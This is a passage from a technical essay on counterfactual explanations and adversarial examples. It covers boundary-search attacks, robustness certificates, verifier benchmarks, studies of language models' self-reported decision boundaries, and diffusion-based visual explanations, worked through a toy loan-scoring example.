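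CGBA's results vary so much because its search depends on the boundary's shape. It searches along a semicircle between the original input and a point on the boundary. For the applicant, a semicircle from (2, 1) to (1, 1) crosses the bank's straight boundary exactly at the closest point, (1.36, 1.48), so one bisection along the arc would find it. With more features, the semicircle must also lie in the right plane, which CGBA estimates from random directions. If the boundary is strongly curved, the arc may cross it far from the closest point.

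Duwe and colleagues also took the shortest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet image. The average length was 1.44, or 2.26 without DACES. The attacks therefore fail on different images, and a tester who can make five times as many queries will get a better estimate of the distance to the boundary by running all five.

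## Proving that no closer crossing exists

Running five attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because there may be a closer crossing that none of them found. To show that a crossing is the closest, we also need a lower bound, which is a proof that no smaller change alters the decision. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

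An adviser needs the lower bound because a change that is larger than necessary can include things that don't matter. Suppose the bank's form also records how long the applicant has lived at her address, which doesn't affect her score. A search might return a counterfactual in which she raises both income and savings to 1.5 and stays at her address for two more years. The bank would accept her, but she could wrongly conclude that staying there matters. Under straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual can't include the extra two years, because removing them would give a closer one.

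If a developer reports a model's robustness using a perturbation longer than the shortest one that crosses the boundary, the model looks safer than it is. On the curved score x₁x₂ − 4, DeepFool found a perturbation 50% longer than the shortest one.

For the bank's linear score, the lower bound of 0.6 already follows from Hölder's inequality, and for straight-line distance the proof takes only a few lines. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and multiplying out shows that

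(3δ₁ + 4δ₂)² + (4δ₁ − 3δ₂)² = 25(δ₁² + δ₂²).

The second square is never negative, so the score can't change by more than 5 times the length of the perturbation. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the gradient (3, 4). The applicant at (1, 1) needs to raise her score by 3, so she has to move at least 3/5 = 0.6, which is the length of DeepFool's step. The proof uses the bank's weights and the fact that the score is linear, and it needs no queries.

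### What queries cannot rule out

Suppose that an auditor can't see the weights. She submits a million applications less than 0.6 away from the applicant at (1, 1), and the bank refuses them all. Another bank might use the same rule but also accept everyone in a tiny disc that is centred 0.1 from the applicant and contains none of the points she tested. Both banks would give her the same million answers, so she can't tell whether the closest crossing is 0.6 away or about 0.1. Seeing scores and gradients wouldn't help, because the two banks' could be identical at every point she tested.

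Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Reluplex* with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Earlier work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a version built from neural networks, because the networks accept a continuous range of inputs and could give a wrong instruction for an input between the tested ones.

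Queries can prove a lower bound only under an assumption. The search with a diamond relied on one such assumption, that the refused applicants form a convex region. If only finitely many inputs are possible, she can test them all.

An auditor may also know a limit L on the slope, meaning that the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance. A score of −m then rules out any crossing closer than m/L. The bank's score has a slope of 5. If the auditor knows this limit, a single query at (1, 1), which returns −3, proves that no crossing is closer than 0.6.

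If she knows only that the slope is at most 10, the same query clears a radius of 0.3, so she has to test more points. In a bad case, every point she tests scores −3, and each query clears only another ball of that size. With d features, a ball of radius 0.6 has 2^d times the volume of one of radius 0.3, so she needs at least 2^d queries to cover it. That is 4 for two features, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100. With decisions alone, the slope limit wouldn't help her, because a refusal doesn't show how far the score is below 0.

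### Certifying a model with noise added

Randomised smoothing is a partial exception, because it certifies a modified model from the original model's decisions. The bank would make many copies of each application, add random noise to every copy, and give the applicant the decision that most copies receive. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far this majority decision is safe. If the noise in each feature is normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive the majority decision, no perturbation shorter than

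σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The method works because averaging over noise limits how fast p can change from one input to the next. The smoothed model therefore has a known slope limit, however jagged the original is.

With σ = 0.5, the bank would refuse 88.5% of noisy copies of the application at (1, 1). Φ⁻¹(0.885) is 1.2, so the certified distance is 0.6, which is also the true distance because the boundary is straight. In practice, the bank can only estimate that share. If it refuses 885 of 1,000 copies, it can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 85%, and the certified distance falls to about 0.52.

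The certificate covers only the smoothed model's majority decision, so the original model could still accept everyone in a tiny disc 0.1 away. The certificate protects people only if the bank uses the smoothed model, and it has a small chance of being wrong.

### Reading the network neuron by neuron

Someone who can read the parameters can reason about all inputs at once. Many neural networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Suppose the bank adds one such neuron, h, to its linear score:

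h = max(0, x₁ − 1.2)
f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 + 10h.

Income above 1.2 now earns a bonus. DeepFool still takes a step of 0.6 from (1, 1) and stops, as it did with the earlier income bonus.

An exact method considers two cases. If income is 1.2 or less, the neuron is off, the score is linear, and the closest crossing is 0.63 away. If income is 1.2 or more, the neuron is on, the score is again linear, with a slope of 13 for income, and the closest crossing is 0.37 away, at about (1.35, 1.11). These two cases cover every input, so 0.37 is the shortest distance.

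A logic solver can read the neuron as an either-or statement: either x₁ ≤ 1.2 and h = 0, or x₁ ≥ 1.2 and h = x₁ − 1.2. An integer-programming solver needs inequalities instead. For incomes between 0.4 and 1.6, four of them are enough, with a switch a that can only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ x₁ − 1.2
h ≤ 0.4a
h ≤ x₁ − 0.4 − 0.8a.

When a = 0, h has to be 0. When a = 1, it has to equal x₁ − 1.2.

A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Bound propagation avoids listing them by calculating a ceiling on the score within a given distance. If the ceiling is below 0, no crossing exists within that distance. For example, within 0.3 of (1, 1), the linear part can rise by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Income can't exceed 1.3, so the bonus is at most 1. The score therefore stays at or below −0.5, which is a certificate for a distance of 0.3.

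This ceiling is too high, because no applicant can reach both maximums at once. A tighter method replaces the neuron with a sloping straight line that lies above it, so that the bonus still depends on income. The table shows the ceilings from both methods and the true maximum:

| Distance from (1, 1) | Ceiling, parts bounded separately | Ceiling, sloping line | True maximum, from checking both cases |
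|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.66 | −0.92 |
| 0.34 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

A positive ceiling doesn't show whether a crossing exists. At 0.36, neither method gives a certificate, even though there is no crossing. Many verification programs therefore calculate a ceiling first and split a neuron into its two cases only when the ceiling is too high to rule out a crossing. This strategy is called branch and bound.

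### Why no method is fast for every network

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given range. They showed that a ReLU network can represent 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It gives a list of clauses of the form "a or b or c" and asks whether some choice of yes or no for each variable makes them all true. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the expression

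1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 if at least one of the three is a yes, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up these values counts the true clauses. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the count can reach its maximum could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The problem remains hard when closeness is measured by the number of features changed. Barceló and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that deciding whether changing at most k yes-or-no features can alter a multilayer network's decision is NP-complete. If the decision depends on a single linear score, it is enough to change features in order of how far each one moves the score toward the other decision, starting with the largest.

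These results describe the worst case, and real networks are often easier. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, but Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10% of them. At one input, their solver took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.05, and 609 seconds to prove that none existed within 0.025. The closest crossing therefore lies between those two distances.

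### Exact counterfactuals and exact attacks

MACE, which Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for counterfactual explanations by translating the model, the distance and any rules about plausible inputs into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether any plausible input within a given distance would change the decision. Repeating this check at different distances narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the distance to the closest such input.

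Under L1 distance, the applicant already knows that the bank would accept her at (2, 1), a distance of 1. MACE would check whether a counterfactual exists within a distance of 0.5 (no), then 0.75 (yes), 0.625 (no) and 0.6875 (no). Each "no" proves that there is no counterfactual within that distance, so four checks place the closest one between 0.6875 and 0.75, and ten leave a gap of less than 0.001. MACE stands for "model-agnostic counterfactual explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the method can handle several kinds of model, including trees, forests and small neural networks, but the solver still needs the model's internals.

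In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) applied the same halving procedure to attacks. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on a handwritten-digit network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for ten images, then used the Reluplex solver to search for closer adversarial examples. Under L∞ distance, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the true minimum.

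In many cases the error was well above average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the distance the attack found. This happened because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction, and random restarts did little to help. The 38 finished cases were also unusual, since the attack's average distance over all 90 was 0.063. We can't tell whether the attack came as close to the minimum in the other 52.

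Carlini and colleagues also tested a network trained on adversarial examples. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, this training raised the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can overturn that result for those images. But the true distance fell in 7 of the 35 cases, where the training had made the network easier to fool.

### How large a network can be

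Researchers compare verification programs in a yearly competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question fixes a region of inputs and asks for either a proof that a property holds throughout it or an input that violates the property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. These are some of its results:

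| Networks | Parameters | Input features | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu questions had a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas some had originally taken days. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed changes to only a single pixel, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The transformers were much harder despite being about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Questions about a bank's model with a few dozen features should usually be answerable, but finding the closest crossing takes several of them for each applicant.

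The second-place program, Vibecheck, came close to the winner's score. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Verification programs also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers on the main set of questions, and the winner gave one. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result deserves some suspicion because ACT made ten errors elsewhere, and the questions' designers had removed most cases with adversarial examples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which real networks don't use. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

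### Explanations that are certificates

A certificate can also hold some features fixed instead of limiting the distance. Suppose a bank accepts only applicants who have high savings, or who have both a high income and a steady job. An applicant with neither high savings nor a high income is refused whether or not she has a steady job. Those two facts therefore explain the refusal and prove that changing only her job status can't reverse it.

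Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, study explanations of this kind. They define an explanation as a smallest set of feature values that guarantees a decision, where smallest means that no value can be left out. A counterexample is a smallest set that guarantees a different decision. For refusals, the bank's rule gives two of each:

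| Explanations of a refusal | Counterexamples to a refusal |
|---|---|
| No high savings, no high income | High savings |
| No high savings, no steady job | High income and a steady job |

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample in at least one feature. Otherwise, a single applicant could match both, and the bank would have to accept and refuse her at once. This also lets us calculate one list from the other. An explanation for a refusal has to contradict both "high savings" and "high income and a steady job", and the smallest ways to do that are the two explanations in the table.

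This duality is separate from the objective that counterfactuals and adversarial examples share. Explanations are reasons why the current decision holds, and counterexamples are conditions under which it fails. The theorem connects the complete lists of both without using distance. Ignatiev and colleagues use distance only afterwards, to obtain the closest adversarial example by choosing the counterexample nearest to the original input and leaving all other features unchanged.

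### Asking a language model for its own boundary

Users of language models can simply ask the model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could ask for a prediction on every one and find the closest counterfactual by queries alone.

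When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that changed the prediction but was far too distant. OpenAI's o3 changed the prediction every time, but overshot the closest counterfactual by 16% to 50% of the greatest possible distance, depending on the task. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it set every feature to its largest possible value in 46% of cases.

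On the income task, the average share of answers that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% when the models were asked for the smallest change, because most of the changes they suggested were then too small. No model found a closest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any task.

The models most likely failed because they did not predict their own behaviour. A DeepSeek model did not try to do so in any of 30 samples of its written reasoning, and instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Unstable predictions don't fully explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Difficulty with measuring distance can't explain all the failures either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four options in a separate test.

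Models' counterfactuals may be less reliable in other settings, even when the model isn't asked to keep the change small. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that models' predictions often disagreed with the counterfactuals the models had generated, across several model families and datasets.

Much stronger models have since replaced the seven that Mayne and colleagues tested and may do better, but among those seven, the more capable models did not clearly do better. A user can check a suggested counterfactual with one query by submitting it in a new conversation. Checking that it is the closest took Mayne and colleagues up to 1,936 queries, and was possible only because they had limited each task to between two and four features with a fixed list of values.

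## Telling an explanation from an error, and repairing the search

A law student has a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3, and a neural network predicts below-average first-year grades. A search for the smallest change that would raise the prediction to the average returns a grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages normally stop at 4, so no student could follow this advice. The search still worked as specified, because the new values produce the requested prediction and are the closest it found by plain squared distance.

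The student is one of five in the law-school experiment by Wachter and colleagues. They fixed race first at 0 (white) and then at 1 (Black), because capping it between 0 and 1, as attacks on images do with pixels, would still have allowed fractions. The closer of the two answers always had race at 0. They compared plain squared distance with a version that divides each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, and with the distance they recommend, the L1 norm rescaled by median absolute deviation.

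The table gives the grade average followed by the exam score. Every answer in the last three columns also sets race to white.

| Student | Original values | Plain squared distance | Rescaled squared distance | Rescaled L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2, white | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, Black | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
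| 4, Black | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5, white | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The sensible answers and the absurd ones lie on the same decision boundary. Wachter and colleagues printed 30 answers in all, with race clamped or free, and a single formula fits them to within about one exam point:

exam score = 42 − 2.6 × grade average + 16 × race.

One point of grade average has about the same effect on this network's output as 2.6 exam points. Under plain squared distance, the smallest change alters each feature in proportion to its effect, so the search moved the grades about 2.5 times as far as the exam score. Rescaling makes the exam score the easier feature to change, and the L1 norm then limits the change to the exam score alone.

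The formula also shows that the network treats a Black student like a white student with 16 fewer exam points. The third student's final explanation is therefore an exam score of 33.5 and a different race. The student can't act on that, although it is good evidence for a complaint. If race is kept fixed, as usable advice requires, the formula gives an exam score of about 49, 21 points above the student's own. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. The three white students' explanations, for example, don't include race, though they come from the same model.

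The recommended distance divides by each feature's median absolute deviation. If more than half of the people in a dataset share the same value of a yes-or-no feature, that deviation is 0, so the feature needs another scale.

### Do the two searches find the same thing?

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations: attacks use unsuitable distance measures, and the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. Some attacks change a single pixel, the sparsest change possible, and a person can see the change but learns nothing from it. Other attacks still work after someone prints the altered image and photographs it with a cheap camera, so such images are clearly possible.

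Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that they differ in what the input features mean. Income means something to the person receiving the explanation, but the redness of one pixel does not. They suggest describing changes in a network's internal units instead. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. They admit that few neurons have such a clear meaning. Researchers have found one that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

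Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment. Imagine a classifier of handwritten digits that is right about every image that has a right answer. A search can still start from a 3 and find the closest image that the classifier labels 9, which will be a 9 that looks rather like a 3. This is a counterfactual, but nobody can fool a classifier that is always right, so it has no adversarial examples. The two kinds of object therefore can't be identical. He defines them as follows:

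- An alternative is any input that receives a different decision from the original.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from the original.
- An input is misclassified if the model's decision differs from the true label.
- An adversarial is an alternative that lies within a chosen distance, ε, and is misclassified.

A counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual presented so that a person can understand it. Together, these definitions allow four outcomes within the distance ε:

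| | The new decision is right | The new decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative is closer | Counterfactual | Counterfactual and adversarial |
| A closer alternative exists | Neither | Adversarial |

Freiesleben's argument refutes the claim that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are identical. Browne and Swift themselves describe adversarial examples as inputs that a network misclassifies, but their formula omits this condition. The published version of Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* adds a comparison with the peaks and valleys of a smooth curve, which are different things even though both minimise the steepness of its slope.

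The shared objective does not distinguish an explanation from an error, as the example of the refused loan applicant shows. Her closest crossing is at (1.36, 1.48), where 3x₁ + 4x₂ reaches 10. If people with a total of 10 or more repay their loans, the bank is right to accept her there. If only people with 11 or more repay, accepting her is a mistake, and the same point is an adversarial example. The model, the distance and the objective are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information about who repays, however much access the search has to the model.

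Freiesleben's definitions are also hard to apply to loans. He accepts that only inputs with a true label can be adversarial, but Browne and Swift point out that when an institution's decision determines who gets credit, there is no independent truth to compare it with. A bank could define the true label as whether the applicant would repay, but it never finds this out for the people it refuses. Freiesleben's example of an applicant who reports two extra pets depends on the same unknown fact. If she would have repaid, her lie leads to the right decision and isn't an adversarial example, though the bank would still call it fraud.

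His requirement of maximal closeness also needs a small correction. He writes that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does, but there may be no closest alternative. For example, the bank accepts a customer at (2, 2) with a score of 4 and refuses only scores below 0. Every refusal is therefore more than 0.8 away, and for each one there is another slightly closer, so none is the closest. This rarely matters in practice because computers round numbers.

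The meaning of the features can't define the difference between explanations and adversarial examples, because attackers also target tables of meaningful features, and some methods produce understandable counterfactuals for images. Freiesleben rejects definitions based on the user's aims, such as explaining a change or hiding it, because the same point would then change category depending on who used it. Browne and Swift do, however, identify what makes a result useful as an explanation. Whether a person can understand a change is separate from whether the new decision is right, so a single result can be both an intelligible explanation and an error.

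### Why images yield errors and tables yield advice

To explain why the same search behaves so differently, Freiesleben starts with how much of the input space the training data cover. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures with 28 by 28 pixels and 256 brightness levels, while the standard training set of digits has 60,000. A loan form with two features and 100 possible values for each can be filled in only 10,000 ways, and a large bank may have customers near most of them.

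Real images of different classes are also far apart. If two photographs for Inception-v3 differ by 0.25 in each of their 268,203 values, the straight-line distance between them is about 130. The gradient attack in the ZOO experiments changed the label by moving an image an average of only 0.37. The nearest point across the decision boundary is then about 350 times closer than a photograph of something else. It lies in a region where the model had no training examples and its decisions are unreliable. The picture still shows the original object, so the new label is almost certainly wrong.

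The applicant's nearest crossing is 0.6 away, so the search takes her more than half the distance to the nearest real customer whom the bank accepted, who is 0.98 away at (1.4, 1.9) in the earlier NICE example. Freiesleben adds that models for tabular data often extrapolate better, that the features depend on one another in simpler ways, and that explanation methods favour sparse changes and often rule out unrealistic ones. None of this guarantees a correct decision. He leaves open whether a better distance measure would also reduce the errors on images.

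### Checking for a path to real cases

A model can behave erratically on tabular data too. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the same class, and the model's decision never changes along the path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no correctly classified training example.

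The bank's linear score has no such pockets, because a straight line between two accepted points never leaves the accepted region. If the bank also accepts everyone in a tiny disc 0.1 from the applicant, that disc is a pocket. Telling the applicant to move there would be telling her to exploit a quirk of the model, unless the disc contains a customer whom the bank was right to accept.

Laugel and colleagues test for pockets around a given case in four steps:

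1. Find the closest training example that the model correctly assigns to the other class, and draw a ball around the case that just reaches it.
2. Label many random points in the ball with the model, and keep those that receive the other decision.
3. Join points that lie within a small distance of each other. Any group that includes the training example is justified.
4. Extend the search outwards, one training example at a time, to see whether the remaining groups connect to a more distant example. Groups that stop growing without a connection are unjustified.

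They trained a random forest of 200 trees on 70% of each dataset and tested the remaining cases. For house prices in Boston, they also trained a support vector classifier, which typically has a smoother boundary. In a second test, they took the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified and checked the answers of three explanation methods, including Growing Spheres.

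| Data and model | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified | Justified answers in risky cases, by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, support vectors | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
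| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

The 63% figure that Laugel and colleagues emphasise as the lowest share of justified answers deserves little weight. The Iris data describe only 150 flowers, so a single risky flower would raise the average share well above 0.05%. The two Iris entries can't both be right, probably because of an error in the units. On the housing and recidivism data, the methods did better than choosing randomly among nearby counterfactuals, which would have been wrong at least a quarter of the time, but 6% of Growing Spheres' answers in risky recidivism cases still had no support in the data.

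Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest crossing, produced justified counterfactuals no more often than either the method that changes the fewest features or the one that seeks a confident new decision. Laugel and colleagues suggest that moving further away helps a search avoid small pockets. An adviser may therefore have to choose between the closest crossing and one that real cases support.

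The test needs training data, which an outsider rarely has, and it becomes slow and unreliable with many features because random points no longer fill the ball. It may also fail to detect adversarial examples on images. In their conclusion, Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples count as justified. If so, a path along which the label never changes could connect a panda image with adversarial noise to real pictures of the wrong animal.

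### Searching only among realistic inputs

A program can restrict the search to realistic inputs instead of checking the result afterwards. Such methods use a generative model, which has learned from real data to turn short lists of numbers, called codes, into realistic inputs. A second network, the encoder, turns the original input into a code. The program then looks for the smallest change to the code that changes the decision.

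Suppose the bank's records show that savings rise by two units for every unit of income. A simple generator could turn a code z into the customer (z, 2z − 1). The applicant at (1, 1) has a code of 1. Her score as a function of the code is 11z − 14, so the bank accepts her once z reaches 1.27, at (1.27, 1.55). That point is 0.61 from her starting point, slightly further than the closest crossing, but it describes a typical customer.

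C-CHVAE, the explanation method, and NAE, the "natural adversarial example" attack, both search this way. If I(x) is the code of the original input, G the generator and h the model's decision, C-CHVAE looks for the smallest δ such that

h(G(I(x) + δ)) ≠ h(x),

and NAE looks for the code z̃ closest to I(x) such that

h(G(z̃)) ≠ h(x).

Writing z̃ as I(x) + δ turns the second problem into the first. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that, for this equivalence to hold, both methods must use the same generator and encoder, and C-CHVAE, which can hold features such as age fixed, must let every feature change. As originally designed, the two methods use different kinds of generator, so they can return different answers.

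Even when the objectives match, the answers may differ, because both methods draw random codes at growing distances from the original. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that if the generator's output never moves by more than L per unit of change in the code, and the two methods succeed at distances r₁ and r₂ from the original code, their answers are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart. This follows because the answers lie within Lr₁ and Lr₂ of the input that the generator rebuilds from the original code. The limit would hold even if the methods had moved in opposite directions, so it is weak evidence that they agree. The near-perfect rank correlations reported earlier are much better evidence.

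Realism therefore can't separate explanations from attacks. If only people with a total of 11 or more repay, accepting the applicant at (1.27, 1.55) would be a mistake, even though she would look like an ordinary customer. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision-makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. The bank would be tricking its model if the change it recommended affected the applicant's score without making her more likely to repay.

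A generator can also introduce changes of its own. An applicant at (1, 1.2) doesn't lie on the simple generator's line, and the nearest point it can produce is (1.08, 1.16). Replacing her with that point raises her income by 0.08 before the search begins. With a poor generator, this replacement could change the decision by itself, and the search would count as successful before it had taken a step.

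In recent work, Goldwasser and Hooker apply the idea to images by running a gradient attack on an image's code and using a set of image descriptors to measure which attributes changed. This partly meets Browne and Swift's demand for meaningful features, as long as the descriptors cover the attributes that matter. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) found that a search among codes can still exploit a classifier's weaknesses. Replacing the standard classifier with an adversarially trained one improved every measure of quality. Results improved further with a method that also kept the whole path from the original to the counterfactual close to robust image features.

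*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) criticises methods that look only for the closest realistic image. In its example, either darkening the hair or adding a beard changes a classifier's answer from "blond" to "non-blond". The bearded picture is realistic, but if the hair is still blond, the new label is wrong. The picture is then an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense, provided it is close enough to the original. It is also a very informative explanation, because it shows that the classifier uses beards to judge hair colour.

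### Training the model to have better crossings

Another repair is to change the model through adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to label the altered inputs correctly. Small, meaningless changes then no longer flip the model's label, so a search has to make the input look more like the other class.

*Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured this effect on handwritten digits and California housing data. For each dataset, Senthilkumar trained one small network normally and three with attacks of increasing strength. Senthilkumar then ran the search five times to produce counterfactuals for 100 inputs. The search objective included a term that favours inputs that are typical of the new class by the network's own measure.

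Senthilkumar scored each counterfactual by its average distance from its 100 nearest neighbours in the new class, so lower numbers mean more realistic results. One set of searches stopped once the new class had a probability above 50%, just past the boundary. The other continued until the network's gradient almost vanished, deep inside the new class. These are the results for the normal network and the one trained on the strongest attacks:

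| Data and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Distance from real cases, at the boundary | Distance from real cases, deep inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits, adversarial | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, normal | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, adversarial | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On digits, adversarial training brought counterfactuals deep inside the new class 43% closer to real cases, but those at the boundary only 6% closer. The pictures people associate with robust classifiers, in which a 3 turns into a convincing 8, come from searches that go well past the closest crossing. On the housing data, by contrast, counterfactuals at the boundary became 29% more realistic, and those deep inside became 17% less realistic. Senthilkumar suggests that the training moved the region the network treats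 as most typical away from the real data.

The improvement on housing data reduced accuracy by almost nine percentage points, which few banks would accept for better explanations. Even with better training, the counterfactuals would describe the retrained network, so a bank that keeps using the old one couldn't offer them as explanations of its decisions.

Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example requires the new decision to be wrong. *Counterfactual Training* reuses counterfactuals as adversarial examples without checking this. Skipping the check is convenient for training, but it could teach a model to ignore a small change that should alter the decision.

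Some methods use a second, robust classifier to guide the search and leave the original unchanged. *Back to the Feature* (2025) describes one that adjusts the original classifier's gradient to agree more closely with the robust classifier's. The resulting edits make more sense to people, but they depend on both models, so a viewer can't tell which model an edit explains.

### Filtering the changes to an image

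Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, wanted to explain ordinary image classifiers without retraining them. Their method, ACE, places a diffusion model in front of the classifier during the search. A diffusion model creates images by removing noise in many small steps, and ACE uses it as a filter:

1. Add some noise to the current image, then let the diffusion model remove it. For faces, this used 5 of the model's 50 steps.
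2. Give the cleaned image to the classifier, and compute the gradient back through the classifier and all the cleaning steps.
3. Change the image so that the desired label becomes more likely, with a penalty for distance from the original. Repeat 50 times.
4. Mark the regions that changed most. Restore the original pixels everywhere else, and use the diffusion model to blend the two parts.

Cleaning removes the fine noise that ordinary attacks rely on, so only broader changes can alter the label during the search. The final step matters because the filter also makes unintended changes, such as a new hairstyle when the search was meant to add a smile.

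On a collection of celebrity faces, ACE changed the classifier's output for smiling or age in more than 99% of cases. Jeanneret and colleagues compared it with DiME, their earlier diffusion method, using a standard measure of how much a set of pictures differs from real ones. For smiles, ACE scored 1.27 and DiME 3.17, where lower is better. But this test compared the results with the pictures they came from, which favors ACE because it leaves most pixels untouched. When Jeanneret and colleagues used a separate set of pictures for the comparison, ACE scored 3.97 and DiME 4.89, which reduced ACE's lead from 60% to 19%.

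The results were much worse for ImageNet photographs. ACE had to turn zebras into sorrel horses, cheetahs into cougars and Egyptian cats into Persian cats, or the reverse. It changed between 47% and 97% of the labels, depending on the pair and the distance, and the pictures were far less realistic than the faces. Jeanneret and colleagues think the classifier also relies on the background, so it makes little sense to choose a target class without considering the scene.

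They also tested two explanations on real people. Many of the pictures that changed "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed a person with and without one, and the frown changed the classifier's label. Other pictures suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence.

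These tests involved very few people, but they are more convincing than realism scores because the diffusion model had no part in the final photographs. They also produced misclassifications. The classifier treated frowning as a sign of age, and high cheekbones as a sign of smiling in someone who wasn't smiling. The explanations were useful because they revealed errors that a developer could understand and try to fix.

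A filter can also make a classifier look more sensible than it is. The same face classifier would probably change its answer if invisible noise were added, but ACE is designed to keep such changes out of its results. Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues, whom Senthilkumar cites, similarly argue that a search that puts realism first can return plausible pictures that don't reflect what the model has learned. A developer who wants to know how fragile the classifier is should also run an ordinary attack. ACE's pictures aren't counterfactuals by Freiesleben's strict definition if distance is measured in pixels, because much closer images that change the classifier's answer usually exist.

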